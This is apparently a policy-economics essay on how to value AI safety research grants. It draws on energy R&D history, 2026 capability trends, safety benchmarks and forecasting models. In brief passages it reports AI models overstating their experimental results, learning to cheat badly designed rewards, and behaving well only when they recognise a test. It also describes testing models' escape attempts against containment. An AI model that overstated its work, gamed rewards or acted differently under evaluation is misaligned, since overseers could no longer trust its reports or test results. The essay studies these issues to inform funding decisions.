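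The National Research Council reports these results for the three most successful projects, in 1999 dollars:

| Technology | Department's research cost | Savings if it would never have arrived otherwise | Savings from a five-year lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficient refrigerator compressors | $1.6 million | $9 billion | $7 billion |
| Electronic ballasts, which control the current in fluorescent lights | $6 million | $32 billion | $15 billion |
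| Window glass with a heat-reflecting coating | $4 million | $37 billion | $7.7 billion |

The rule removes about a fifth of the benefit for compressors and four-fifths for windows. Coated glass reached about 35% of window sales by 1993 and then levelled off, so a version arriving five years later would have caught up by about 1997. The department gets no credit for windows sold after that. For compressors, the committee counted only models sold up to 1990, before a later version would have had much time to catch up.

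The committee's approach is the closest precedent for valuing getting a safety method sooner. Like the formula for an earlier safeguard, it credited public money only for the time between the actual arrival date and the date expected without that money. The committee already knew the actual arrival dates, whereas an appraiser of safety research has to forecast both dates.

### What happens when the lead changes

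With a ten-year lead, the windows would have been worth $20 billion instead of $7.7 billion. At the average rate for the first five years, even a one-year lead would have been worth about $1.5 billion, nearly 400 times what the department spent, so the case for the project doesn't depend on the exact length of the lead.

For the programme as a whole, the lead matters much more. The department spent about $7 billion on efficiency research, and the case studies found about $30 billion of savings. If the savings shrink in proportion to the lead, the lead must be longer than about 14 months for them to cover the cost. The committee added up savings from different years without discounting them. At a rate of 3%, a dollar saved 20 years after the research is worth 55 cents, so discounting would lengthen the lead needed. But the case studies covered only about a fifth of the spending, and some of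 the other projects must have saved something, which would shorten it.

Nicholls, McDonald and Ryan, in *Estimating the Benefits from Buildings Technologies*, complain that the five-year rule has "no basis of support in the literature". They are right that five years was a convention, though they had an interest in a more generous rule, since they worked for the department and one of its laboratories and had prepared the first estimates for the committee. They propose an "x-year rule", in which the analyst chooses a lead for each technology and allows a longer one for early-stage research, which companies have less reason to fund.

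The committee's own case studies support them. For refrigerator compressors, it thought that the new models would probably have arrived about ten years later without the department. For electronic ballasts, it doubted that companies would have made them so early, or even at all. Two firms held nearly 90% of the market for the older magnetic type and would have had to scrap working factories to switch. One of them acquired the new technology from a small company that the department had funded, then kept it off the market. The small company regained partial control of the technology in 1990, after six years of litigation.

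A longer lead isn't always the fairer choice, though. The department claimed $5 billion of savings from a more efficient oil burner that it had not invented. The burner had been available for at least ten years, but hardly anybody used it. The department spent $7 million on testing it, training technicians and persuading dealers, and within five years of the programme's end the burner had the whole market for new burners. The General Accounting Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, argued that companies would probably have achieved this within five years anyway, and the department agreed to limit its claim.

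An x-year rule would be more accurate if the analyst were impartial, but a project's promoter could inflate x. The committee's fixed rule at least treated every project alike. For safety research, the funder could sensibly compromise by setting a standard lead for each type of work and requiring evidence for any longer lead.

Even with a fixed lead, it is unclear how much of the benefit belongs to the public funder. In most cases the committee found no reliable way to separate the department's contribution from that of industry. Nicholls and colleagues show that splitting the credit by each party's share of the spending can understate or overstate a funder's contribution. A small grant at the right moment may make the whole project possible, while a large one may only replace money that a company was about to spend.

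### What carries over to AI safety

The payoffs from AI safety research are probably also extremely uneven. The three projects in the table together cost the department less than $12 million, under 0.2% of its efficiency budget, but account for nearly all the savings the committee could price. The National Research Council found the same pattern in industrial research and saw no way to tell beforehand which projects would "hit the jackpot". If each of the ministry's twenty teams has a 5% chance of a major success, there is a 36% chance that none of them has one. An evaluator who later found no major successes would not know whether the ministry had chosen badly or been unlucky.

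A list of past successes is a poor basis for a forecast, and so is a single disappointing round of grants. The National Academies' *Evaluation of the Energy Efficiency Programs* acknowledges that the committee chose its efficiency cases to illustrate the range of the work rather than at random. The cases included failures, such as a gas-fired heat pump that cost $30 million and that the department abandoned twice.

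The department's fossil fuel research returned less when it was rushed. Between 1978 and 1986, after the oil shocks, the department spent $6 billion, much of it on going straight from laboratory tests to huge demonstration plants for making fuel from coal and shale. The economic benefits came to $3.4 billion. From 1986 to 2000, with a wider range of projects and more gradual development, it spent $4.5 billion and produced benefits of $7.4 billion. Falling oil prices explain part of the difference. Still, AI safety funding is now growing with similar urgency, and these figures suggest that a fast-growing budget may earn much less than the average for research.

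Delay reduces the value of safety research much more than that of ordinary research. In Jones and Summers's calculation, ordinary research that takes 20 years to produce benefits keeps more than a third of its value. In the worked example of a grant that brings a safeguard forward, research that delivers in year 8 is worth nothing, because the safeguard would have arrived in year 7 anyway. Safety researchers can probably test ideas faster than people who design refrigerators. But a funder who expects dangerous systems within a decade should be wary of basic research with the usual 20-year lag, unless they have a particular reason to expect faster results.

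For the same reason, a five-year lead would be far too generous for most safety projects. Coated glass took about 17 years to get from the first federal research to its peak market share, so the assumed lead was a little under a third of that time. If a safety method takes two years from first grant to wide use, the same proportion gives a lead of about seven months. Using seven months instead of five weeks in the worked example would raise its benefit-cost ratio from 2 to about 12. But other funders now approve large grants within days, so the real lead could easily be a few weeks. Any lead beyond the length of the exposed window also adds no value.

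Adoption mattered as much as invention in the energy cases. Efficient refrigerators spread partly because federal research showed that they were possible, which allowed regulators to tighten efficiency standards. Several states set standards for ballasts, but manufacturers could meet them by improving the old magnetic type, so the standards did little to spread the new type. A containment method that developers aren't required to use might go unused, as the oil burner did. A funder should therefore count the cost of getting a method adopted, and may find that testing and promoting an existing method achieves more than looking for a new one.

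Safety research also has spillovers, but they may be harmful. Myers and Lanahan had good reason to count the outside patents they found as a benefit. An appraiser who treats spillovers from safety research the same way will count any that speed up AI capabilities as a benefit.

Productivity is a poor measure of success for AI safety research. Suppose a safeguard prevents a £1 trillion loss in 2032. Output that year is the same as it would have been if the danger had never existed, so no statistical method can tell the two cases apart from the output data. The measure can even make useful research look harmful. If a safety test leads a company to hold back a dangerous model for three months, productivity grows a little more slowly. A study like Fieldhouse and Mertens's might find no return to AI safety research, as theirs did for defence, however much harm the research had prevented.

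The energy committee tried to price one kind of avoided harm, the damage from oil price shocks. It valued protection against these shocks at $3 to $20 for each barrel of oil the country no longer needed, and at $0.2 billion to $1 billion in total for the efficiency projects. It could do this because oil shocks had happened several times and economists had estimated their cost. AI has not yet caused a comparable national shock, so an appraiser has no price to use.

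The historical estimates provide a standard of comparison. A foundation that counts benefits worldwide could give its £10 million to ordinary science instead, where the next grant might return about 2.5 to 10 times its cost. The safety grant in the worked example has a ratio of 2, so it covers its cost but may return less than a good programme in medicine or agriculture. To prefer the safety grant, the foundation would need to believe that the hazard, the lead or the chance of success is greater than the example assumes.

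## Measurements of AI progress and of safety research

The hazard, the lead and the chance of success all depend on how quickly capabilities and safety methods are advancing now, so a funder would like to observe both rates directly. In late 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic published unusually detailed records of progress in their models' capabilities. Nobody has published a comparable record for safety methods.

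### How fast capabilities are advancing

A company builds a language model in two main stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) across an enormous body of text. Reinforcement learning then rewards it for completing tasks, such as writing code that works. Pretraining loss measures how badly the model predicts unfamiliar text after the first stage:

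loss = −(1/n) × Σ ln p

Here n is the number of tokens in the test text, and p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A lower loss is better. The model typically gave the correct token a probability of about 37% at a loss of 0.99 and about 47% at a loss of 0.76.

OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, from November 2026, gives this figure for the company's models since GPT-3.5, the basis of the original ChatGPT, using OpenAI's own code as the test text. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. A model that scored about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking results on open problems in mathematics. OpenAI expects more transformative abilities between 0.68 and 0.70, but does not know what they will be.

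*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, fits two straight lines to the record of pretraining loss. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since, roughly seven times faster.

The difference matters a great deal to a funder. Going from 0.76 to 0.70 would take 2.7 years at the old pace but less than five months at the new one. If a safety method for the abilities that appear at 0.70 is two years away, it would be ready in time at the old pace but about 19 months late at the new one.

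But the new pace rests on a few models released within a single year. In *gw's Shortform*, a forum post, gw (2026) argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then applied two years of accumulated research and unused computing power at once. OpenAI similarly attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term investment in research and computing, and to a lesser extent to AI doing the research. If this was a one-off catch-up, the average since 2022, roughly 0.06 a year, is a better guide. At that rate, 0.70 and 0.76 are about a year apart.

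The shape of the curve could also be partly an artefact. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Toby Ord has raised this possibility and that OpenAI admits to having little unseen text to test on. Mowshowitz doubts that an artefact explains the acceleration, which is reasonable given the size of the jump.

### What pretraining loss leaves out

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, responded within two weeks. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's own loss curve and called loss an excellent research tool, but objected to using it alone as the basis for a limit on AI development. Loss does not register anything a model gains from reinforcement learning. Kaplan compared it with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into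 one score. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese news report, gives the figures for four OpenAI models:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit based on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3, although o3 was more capable. Three successive versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet had nearly identical losses while their scores rose from 130 to 140. Kaplan also warned that companies could game a loss limit, or respond to it by relying more on reinforcement learning, where badly designed rewards can teach a model to raise its score by cheating.

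OpenAI had already conceded that loss doesn't capture advances outside pretraining, and that figures are hard to compare across companies because they use different test data. One outside comparison comes from Microsoft, which splits text into tokens the same way as OpenAI and had permission to use OpenAI's test set. Its MAI-2 base model scored 0.819.

Broader measures show the acceleration starting at a different time. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, reports in *AI capabilities progress has sped up* that the best score on its index began to rise about 90% faster in April 2024, when loss was hardly changing. The two records are compatible if reinforcement learning drove progress from 2024 and pretraining began to contribute again in 2026. METR also measures the length of the tasks a model can complete, based on how long they take a human. *METR Time Horizons* describes a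 revision of the doubling time for this length from seven months to three and a half, based on models from 2024 and 2025.

All of these measures call for caution. *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, from Epoch AI, examined four measures and found no acceleration in one, possibly because that measure allows models only five attempts and no outside tools, a setting that recent training has neglected. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) notes that METR estimated one model's task length at 12 hours, with a range of 5 to 66 hours. The forum post *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y* compares the Epoch index to IQ, where a 15-point gain doesn't necessarily mean the same thing at every level. If the same is true of the index, a finding that progress is "twice as fast" partly reflects how the analyst built the scale.

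AI may also be improving more slowly at real work than on benchmarks. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses OpenAI's internal data on the length of tasks its models complete with 80% success. Between June and October, that length grew much more slowly than an extrapolation of METR's chart would predict. This is more reassuring about dangers that come from long, messy operations than about dangers such as hacking, where an attacker can check at each step whether the attack has worked.

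Progress in AI capabilities has clearly sped up, but no single number is enough to predict when a dangerous capability will arrive. An appraiser would do better to name the specific capability a safeguard is meant for and use a range of arrival dates throughout the calculation.

### Safety scores that rise with capability

A new model may score better than the last one on a safety test only because it is more capable, in which case the capability-safety frontier hasn't moved.

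In *Safetywashing*, Ren and colleagues (2024) gave each of dozens of models a single capability score, based on standard tests of knowledge and reasoning, then checked how closely results on each safety benchmark followed it. Several followed it very closely, including TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats popular misconceptions. A model that knows more facts naturally does better on it. Resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards, had much less to do with capability. On a test of knowledge useful for building weapons, more capable models knew more and so were rated more dangerous. Ren and colleagues call it "safetywashing" to present capability gains as progress in safety.

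The models in that study are now very old, but the problem remains. In Anthropic's recent automated tests for misaligned behaviour, where a lower score is better, IT之家 reports 3.19 for Haiku 5.5, 3.10 for Sonnet 5.5, 2.79 for Opus 5.5 and 2.67 for Fable 5.2, in order of increasing pretraining scale. Larger models may actually behave better, but Kaplan cautions that they are also better at recognising when they are being tested, and a model that behaves well only under test would also get a good score.

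An analyst can try to subtract the part of a safety gain that capability explains. Suppose that among past models, a safety score rises by 2 points for every 10 points of capability, and that a new model is 20 points more capable and scores 5 points higher on safety. Capability accounts for 4 of those points, which leaves 1 for any new safety method. If scores vary by 2 points from one run to the next, that remaining point could easily be noise.

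Subtracting the effect of capability can also hide real safety work. The companies with the most capable models may also spend the most on safety, in which case the benefit of a method they all adopted would look like an effect of capability. A benchmark that correlates closely with capability can still be useful. If larger models do tell fewer falsehoods, their users are better off, but a funder shouldn't pay for an improvement that companies will get anyway by building larger models.

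### Whether better behaviour carries over

Experiments avoid much of this difficulty because researchers can train similar models in different ways and compare the results. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov and colleagues (2026) did this at Anthropic with older versions of Claude to learn which kinds of training improve a model's behaviour in situations unlike the training examples.

Training the model on cases that resembled the test improved its score on the test but made no difference in separate audits of its behaviour. Training it to advise people who faced ethical dilemmas worked much better, even though the model was now an adviser rather than the one facing temptation. Its own misbehaviour on a test of fictional dilemmas fell to about zero. Training models on stories about AIs behaving well also helped, as did training them on documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement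 of how Claude should act and why.

This is some of the best evidence that alignment research can raise the frontier. A larger model can't explain the gain, and the comparison with direct training shows that if the researchers had looked only at the test score, they might have chosen a method that did nothing for behaviour elsewhere.

However, the result covers only older models from one company, and near-zero misbehaviour on one test of fictional dilemmas does not show that a model would behave safely in a power company's control room. Jack Lindsey, of Anthropic's interpretability team, was more pessimistic in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), writing that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

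The two are compatible, because Kutasov and colleagues found particular kinds of training that carry over, while Lindsey was describing what usually happens. The experiment is stronger evidence about the methods it tested, but Lindsey's judgement is probably the better guide to an untested proposal. In the worked example, a grant with a benefit-cost ratio of 2 had a 5% chance of making a safeguard available sooner. If that 5% was instead the chance of good results in the team's own tests, and only one in three such results holds up in use, the ratio drops to about 0.7.

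A funder can address this by requiring each team to give its method to outsiders, who test it on situations the team hasn't seen. Such testing would have exposed the weakness of direct training in Anthropic's experiment, and it costs far less than another round of research.

### Six weeks on the calendar, three days at the frontier

Delaying dangerous capabilities also improves safety relative to capability. In November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve its security and alignment. The AI Futures Project modelled the effect in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* and estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of 2 to 3 days, at most 7% of the six weeks.

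Such a large difference is plausible because the world reaches a dangerous capability as soon as the first company does. Suppose one company would have reached it on 1 June and a rival on 4 June. If the first company waits six weeks, the capability arrives on 4 June, only three days later. If the rival was already ahead, the wait causes no delay.

Anthropic can also recover some of the time itself, because its smaller-scale research continues during the wait. The training run should then start with better methods and may need less computing power. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, reports that Anthropic has the same concern about a limit on pretraining, since companies held at the limit could spend the time finding better ways to train. Existing models can meanwhile improve through reinforcement learning, a separate stage of training. Earlier in 2026, OpenAI paused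 reinforcement learning for two weeks on models intended for release while it strengthened the security of its research environments, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas*.

The estimate of 2 to 3 days comes from a model of AI progress, so it is only as reliable as that model's assumptions. It may also understate the benefit. If each company's system adds its own hazard, for instance because thieves could steal it, then six weeks without one system removes six weeks of that hazard, regardless of what rivals do.

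The distinction greatly changes the value of a delay. In the worked example, each day in the exposed window carries an expected loss of about £14 million. Postponing the capability by two and a half days would save about £34 million before discounting, and postponing it by six weeks would save £575 million.

Even the six-week delay is hard to verify. According to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical commentary, nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date, and the company had already disclosed a delay of "more than a month" in its October share prospectus. The commentary accepts that there was probably some delay, because false statements in a prospectus carry legal risk. But measuring the delay requires knowing the date that would otherwise have applied, and the only source for that date is Anthropic, which wants credit for the delay.

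Anthropic's other new rule more directly affects the order in which safety and capability advances arrive. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, the company won't use it for research on making models more capable, but safety and security researchers may use it immediately. This gives safety work at Anthropic a two-week head start with each such model, provided that Anthropic, which decides what counts as safety research, classifies it accurately.

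Likewise, a grant that saves one team six weeks doesn't bring the safeguard forward by six weeks if another team was about to finish, or if the safeguard also needs a component that nobody has built. The worked example assumed that a successful grant brings the safeguard itself forward by about five weeks. If the grant saved the team five weeks but brought the safeguard forward by only 7% of that, the benefit-cost ratio would fall from 2 to about 0.14.

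### What happens when research labour becomes cheap

All these estimates could change quickly if AI takes over much of the research. Epoch AI's *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026) tested whether AI can do such work by asking two models to invent a training method as good as one that human researchers had recently found and that the models hadn't seen. Each had thousands of dollars for experiments. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, and both wrote reports that overstated their results. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they had prior information about the human method, so their results are little evidence of whether AI can invent one.

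The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes a similar finding on a smaller scale. METR estimated that human volunteers competing to train a small language model as fast as possible spend about $2,500 of labour on each 1% improvement. Six AI models, each with a budget of up to $10,000, then tried to improve an already highly optimised version. The best two gained about 1% and 1.5%. Using AI was cheaper than human labour only for budgets below a limit that ranged from nothing to $3,300, depending on the model. Stronger models have come out since, so those limits have probably risen.

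Yet AI already seems to speed up research inside the leading companies. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports on METR's investigation at Anthropic, which found capabilities advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in AI research. Anthropic redacted some of the findings that most informed METR's conclusions about risk, so outsiders can't fully check the reasoning. METR's findings are consistent with Epoch AI's test, because a model that can't invent a new training method alone may still save researchers a great deal of time on code and experiments.

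Cheap research labour would let a grant buy more research, but everyone else could buy more too. Roughly,

time gained = research the grant buys ÷ research the field does per year

Suppose labour makes up 60% of a safety project's cost and computing 40%. If AI does the labour at a tenth of the price, the project costs 46% of what it did, and £10 million buys 2.2 times as much research. If the rest of the field also works 2.2 times as fast, the grant still brings the safeguard forward by five weeks. If the field works three times as fast, perhaps because the companies keep their best models for their own staff, the gain shrinks to under four weeks. A funder could avoid that loss by negotiating access to those models for its grantees, which might be worth more to them than extra money.

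Cheap AI labour also speeds up capability research, and it may help there more. The speed of a training run is easy to measure, so an AI system can try thousands of variations and keep the fastest. Checking that a model is trustworthy is much harder. OpenAI expects AI to contribute significantly to alignment and monitoring, but thinks progress there is unlikely to be fast enough to allow pretraining to accelerate as much as it could. In that case the exposed window would lengthen. If the hazard grows as capabilities pull ahead, a grant that brings a safeguard forward by a week would then be worth more than it is today. However, the prospect of cheaper research is also a reason to hold some money back.

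Epoch AI's finding about overstated reports suggests that money might be scarcest for checking results. When AI can produce a plausible safety paper for a few hundred dollars, a funder will receive far more papers than its staff can check. Paying people to replicate results could then achieve more than paying for new ones.

### Dating a safeguard

To see what a grant achieved, a funder would need to know when a safeguard started to work for models at a given level of capability, and to estimate when it would have done so without the grant.

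A funder can observe the date a safeguard first works if it defines "work" beforehand. For a containment method, it might require that a model fail to escape in 300 independent attempts. By a standard statistical rule, that gives 95% confidence that the escape rate is below 3/300, or 1%, provided the model tries as hard in the test as it would elsewhere. Testers would record the model's capability by several measures, since loss alone would rank GPT-4.5 above o3, and would repeat the test on each new generation. The exposed window is the time between the first model to reach a given capability level and the first safeguard to pass the test at that level. No such public record exists, though a body such as the UK AI Security Institute could start one.

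Nobody can observe when a result would have arrived without the grant, but there are ways to estimate it. One is to measure how much later unfunded teams reach the same result independently. The typical delay approximates the typical lead from funding. Another is to follow applicants who narrowly missed out. The Alignment Project rejected hundreds of applicants when it chose its first 60 grants, so there should be many to follow. Both methods will tend to understate the effect, because unfunded teams can read the funded teams' papers and other donors may fund the best rejected proposals.

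Small sample sizes are a bigger obstacle. If 5% of grants lead to a working safeguard, 60 grants would produce about three. Sixty near misses with half that success rate would produce one or two, a difference nobody could distinguish from chance. The ministry would learn even less from its twenty teams. But if funders agreed on common tests and pooled the results of 1,000 grants and 1,000 near misses, they would expect about 50 successes against 25, which is probably enough to detect the effect.

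## Estimates built on forecasts and expert judgement

When measurements are missing, some analysts ask people for estimates and use the answers in a model. Matt Clancy, an economist then at Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), did this for science as a whole, and the Center for AI Safety, an American research non-profit, did it for programmes that bring people into AI safety.

### A year without science

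*The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks* (Clancy 2024) compares a world where science continues as normal with one where it pauses for a year. People lose some income and health because of the pause, but it also postpones a "time of perils", when small groups will be able to engineer viruses deadlier than any in nature. The model leaves out the dangers of AI, because companies drive AI progress and Clancy was studying academic science. The paper therefore doesn't estimate the value of AI safety research, but it addresses the same problem of research that does good and also brings a danger forward.

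The danger comes well before most of the benefits. Discoveries take about 20 years to become technology in rich countries and another 54 to reach the average person, so the benefits start after 74 years. An engineered virus could spread around the world in weeks, and the period of danger starts after only 15 years. It lasts until something transforms society, such as very powerful AI, and in the model the timing of that change doesn't depend on the pace of science. A year of science therefore starts the danger sooner without ending it sooner, just as developing a capability early lengthens the period of exposure.

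In the model, a year of science raises incomes by 0.25% in every later year and moves health forward by about seven months. The model values a year of healthy life as much as raising 200 people's incomes by 1% for a year.

Clancy explains the trade-off with a parent who could delay the danger by one year. The child is born just as the danger begins, and d is the added risk of death each year. The delay spares the child a risk d of dying, which would also mean that the grandchild is never born, so it saves 2d lifetimes on average. But the grandchild loses the benefits of the missing science, worth 0.125% of a lifetime's wellbeing through income and 0.26% through health. The delay is worthwhile if

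2d > 0.125% + 0.26%

or if d is above about 0.19%. The full model, which adds up everyone's wellbeing year by year, puts the threshold at 0.13%. At today's population that is about 10 million deaths a year, roughly the toll of Covid-19 in 2021.

### Two sets of forecasts

Clancy took the size of the danger from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 170 people forecast risks up to 2100. Half were superforecasters, who have a record of accurate short-term forecasts, and half were subject experts. They debated within their own group and then in mixed teams, and could revise their forecasts after each round. Clancy's model uses the final medians of up to 89 superforecasters and 14 biosecurity experts.

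| | Superforecasters | Biosecurity experts |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that an engineered virus kills over 1% of people by 2100 | 4% | 10.25% |
| Added risk of death per year in the period of danger | 0.0021% | 0.0385% |
| Risk of extinction per year in the period of danger | 0.00016% | 0.023% |
| Return on science, ignoring extinction | 68 | 48 |
| Value of the future above which faster science does net harm | 19,000 years | 95 years |

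The return is the value of a dollar spent on science relative to a dollar given to someone who earns $50,000 a year. The last row gives the value of the future in units of one year of the whole world's wellbeing at its present level.

The forecasters gave only the first row directly. Clancy derived the annual risks using extra assumptions, for instance that pandemics killing between 10% and 99.9% of people kill 20% on average. The groups' estimates differ by a factor of about 2.5 for the probability of a large engineered pandemic, 18 for yearly deaths and 143 for extinction, for which there are no past cases to learn from.

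The forecasts of deaths don't change the conclusion. The return would be 69 with no danger at all, and even the experts' figures lower it only to 48. The choice of health model matters more. A simpler model, in which lower death rates make the population grow faster indefinitely, gives returns of 326 and 239 instead. Clancy prefers a figure of about 60, which is well above Jones and Summers's ratios, partly because it counts benefits worldwide and treats a dollar as worth more to poorer people.

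### Why the sign depends on extinction

If an engineered virus could end civilisation, an extra year of danger also puts the whole future at risk. To a close approximation, faster science is then worthwhile only if

benefit of a year of science > yearly risk of extinction × value of the future

In Clancy's preferred version, the benefit of a year of science equals about 0.03 years (11 days) of the world's present wellbeing. Dividing 0.03 by the superforecasters' risk estimate of 0.00016% gives the 19,000 years in the table. The experts' risk estimate is much higher and the benefit slightly lower, which gives 95 years.

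Whether speeding up science does good or harm depends on whose forecast is right and how much the future counts, so better data on the benefits of science would not settle it. Freeman and Groom's discount rate formula gives people's wellbeing 0.5% less weight for each year of delay. If population stays constant and incomes grow by 1% a year, that makes the future worth about 400 years of present wellbeing. At that value, science should speed up on the superforecasters' figures but pause on the experts'. Someone who counts all generations equally, and expects them to live at least as well as people do now for 100,000 years, would favour a pause on either forecast.

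### When the research is protective

Clancy also considers science that makes the period of danger safer but still starts it a year sooner. If a year of better science cuts the yearly risk by 0.26%, the same proportion by which it normally cuts other causes of death, the threshold on the experts' figures rises only from 95 to 111 years. To lower the total risk of extinction, the research would have to cut the yearly risk by about 2%. In the model, society has a 2% chance each year of changing beyond recognition, so the danger lasts 50 years on average, and an extra year lengthens it by about 2%.

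Research might also end the danger sooner. American funding for infectious disease research rose sharply after the AIDS epidemic began, and Covid-19 led to more clinical trials than would be expected from its potential death toll alone. If faster science brings the end of the danger forward by at least as much as the start, it no longer adds to the risk. If scientists have already published the crucial discoveries, a pause can't delay the danger, so science is worth having however large the risk is.

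Purely protective research, which doesn't bring any danger forward, is much easier to appraise. Suppose the future is worth 400 years of present wellbeing, and research cuts the yearly risk of extinction by 1% for as long as the danger lasts. On the experts' figures, that research is worth about 16 days of the world's wellbeing, which is more than a year of ordinary science is worth. On the superforecasters' figures, it is worth less than three hours. The research is beneficial on either set of figures, so the choice between them affects only how much to pay for it. A funder who can't decide between the forecasts therefore has good reason to prefer safety projects with little spillover to capabilities.

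### Which forecasters to believe

Clancy thinks there is about a three in four chance that the superforecasters are right, partly because the participants who best predicted one another's forecasts expected less danger. Among superforecasters, the fifth who were most accurate at predicting others' forecasts put the chance of extinction from any cause by 2100 at 0.4%, while the least accurate fifth put it at 7%. But this is weak evidence, since someone with an unusual view may misjudge how many people share it even if the view is correct.

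More tellingly, the third of participants who worried most about AI saw a 0.14% chance that a natural disaster, such as an asteroid or a supervolcano, would kill over a tenth of humanity by 2100, while the third who worried least saw a 0.01% chance. AI has no bearing on asteroids, so temperament probably explains some of the difference. Clancy suspects that pessimists are more likely to become experts on catastrophe, whereas superforecasters have corrected their general optimism or pessimism by seeing how their forecasts turned out. However, they did so on short-term questions about ordinary events.

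There is little evidence of how well experts forecast biological attacks. For a 2014 report by Gary Ackerman, specialists estimated how likely various groups were to carry out such attacks between 2013 and 2022. Their central estimates add up to 2.75 attacks, and there was apparently one. But if the expected number had been 2.75 and the attacks were independent, there would still have been a 24% chance of one or none.

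The higher forecast dominates any average of the two, so averaging doesn't avoid the choice between them. If the experts have a one in four chance of being right, the average yearly risk of extinction is 36 times the superforecasters' figure, and the threshold for the value of the future falls from 19,000 years to about 480. Clancy then halves the experts' share of the risk twice, once because the dangerous discoveries may already exist and once because faster science may bring safety sooner. This leaves about a 6% chance that faster science isn't worth the risk of extinction, and raises the threshold to just under 2,000 years.

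Clancy declines to multiply that 6% by a value for the future because he thinks such models are too far removed from experience. He recommends pursuing faster science and lower risk as separate goals, with separate policies. That is sensible for a funder with two budgets, but a single AI safety project may advance both capabilities and safeguards, so its funder still has to weigh one against the other.

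The forecasts are also more than two years old, and the assumption about AI may be the most out of date. Most of the 2% yearly chance of radical change comes from a 1.6% chance of transformative AI. If the total is 5% instead, the chance that society is still recognisable after 74 years, when the benefits of science arrive, falls from 22% to about 2%. The chance that it is still recognisable in year 15, when the danger starts, falls only from 74% to 46%. After the acceleration of 2026, 5% doesn't look high. If that figure is right, the return on ordinary science in this model is far below 60, whichever group was right about viruses.

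### Counting research years

In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers advice charity, Clancy used invented numbers to show why a funder might improve scientific institutions instead of funding more science. Spending on science is about $360 billion a year. If $1 billion a year made all of that science 10% more productive, and each dollar spent on science yields $70 of social value, the gain would be about $2.5 trillion a year. The estimate is so large because it applies a guessed improvement to a very large amount of existing work, as do the highest estimates for AI safety programmes.

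The Center for AI Safety published its estimates in *Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research* and *Cost-effectiveness of professional field-building programs for AI safety research* (2023). They measure benefits in quality-adjusted research years. One such year is 2,000 hours of work, done now, by a research scientist of average ability at peak productivity. The topic must be as relevant to safety as adversarial robustness, the study of how models withstand inputs designed to fool them. For each year of a participant's career, the model multiplies

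share of a full year worked × type of researcher × ability × relevance of topic × productivity × time discount × chance of staying in AI

It adds up the years over a 60-year period and subtracts the total expected without the programme. In the simplest example, a $200,000 programme supports ten undergraduates. Each has a 2% chance of becoming a research scientist, and the programme would lead those who do to spend 58 years on adversarial robustness instead of something irrelevant. The gain is 10 × 2% × 58 = 11.6 research years, or 58 per $1 million before discounting.

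| Programme | Cost | Research years gained | Research years per $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlas Fellowship for school students | $9,000,000 | 43 | 4.7 |
| Summer course for undergraduates | $330,000 | 6.4 | 19 |
| Funding one PhD student for five years | $250,000 | 8.7 | 35 |
| Student group at a top university | $350,000 | 50 | 140 |
| Funding one scientist for a year | $500,000 | 84 | 170 |
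| Research stipends for undergraduates | $50,000 | 17 | 340 |
| Prize for detecting hidden flaws planted in models | $65,000 | 26 | 390 |
| Workshop at a leading conference | $110,000 | 360 | 3,300 |
| Social event at a leading conference | $5,200 | 150 | 29,000 |

In the model, one scientist working for one year produces 84 research years. The scientist is assumed to have ten times the average ability and to work on a topic ten times as relevant as adversarial robustness, which gives 100 research years before discounting removes 16. The model also assumes that without the money the scientist would have done research of no relevance to safety. If there is an even chance that another funder would have paid for the same work, the estimate falls to 42.

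The social event cost about $15 per person, which implies roughly 350 guests. A gain of 150 research years is about five months of research per guest, and the Center's rough count of guests included anyone who stayed for more than five minutes. The model can produce this result because it values a professor's time at ten times a scientist's, many of the guests were professors, and even a very slight change in what they study adds up over a career.

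The size of that change is a guess. For the prize, the Center assumes that 2% of later research by scientists, professors and PhD students shifts towards the prize's topic, which raises the average relevance of their work from 5.05 to 5.15. It asked people who run such programmes for these figures, then adjusted them for consistency. It concedes that this is "not a robust method for estimating such an important parameter", and suggests comparing participants' research before and after with that of a control group. The result is proportional to the assumed change, so the 29,000 would fall to 2,900 if the social event shifted research by a tenth as much.

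Discounting reduces the estimated value of research careers much more when they start later. The estimate for the undergraduate stipends falls from 18,000 to 340 research years per $1 million after adjusting for productivity, people leaving AI and time. The estimate for the Atlas Fellowship, whose participants are the youngest, falls by a factor of about 70. The estimates for the professional programmes fall by a factor of only about 14, because their participants are already doing research.

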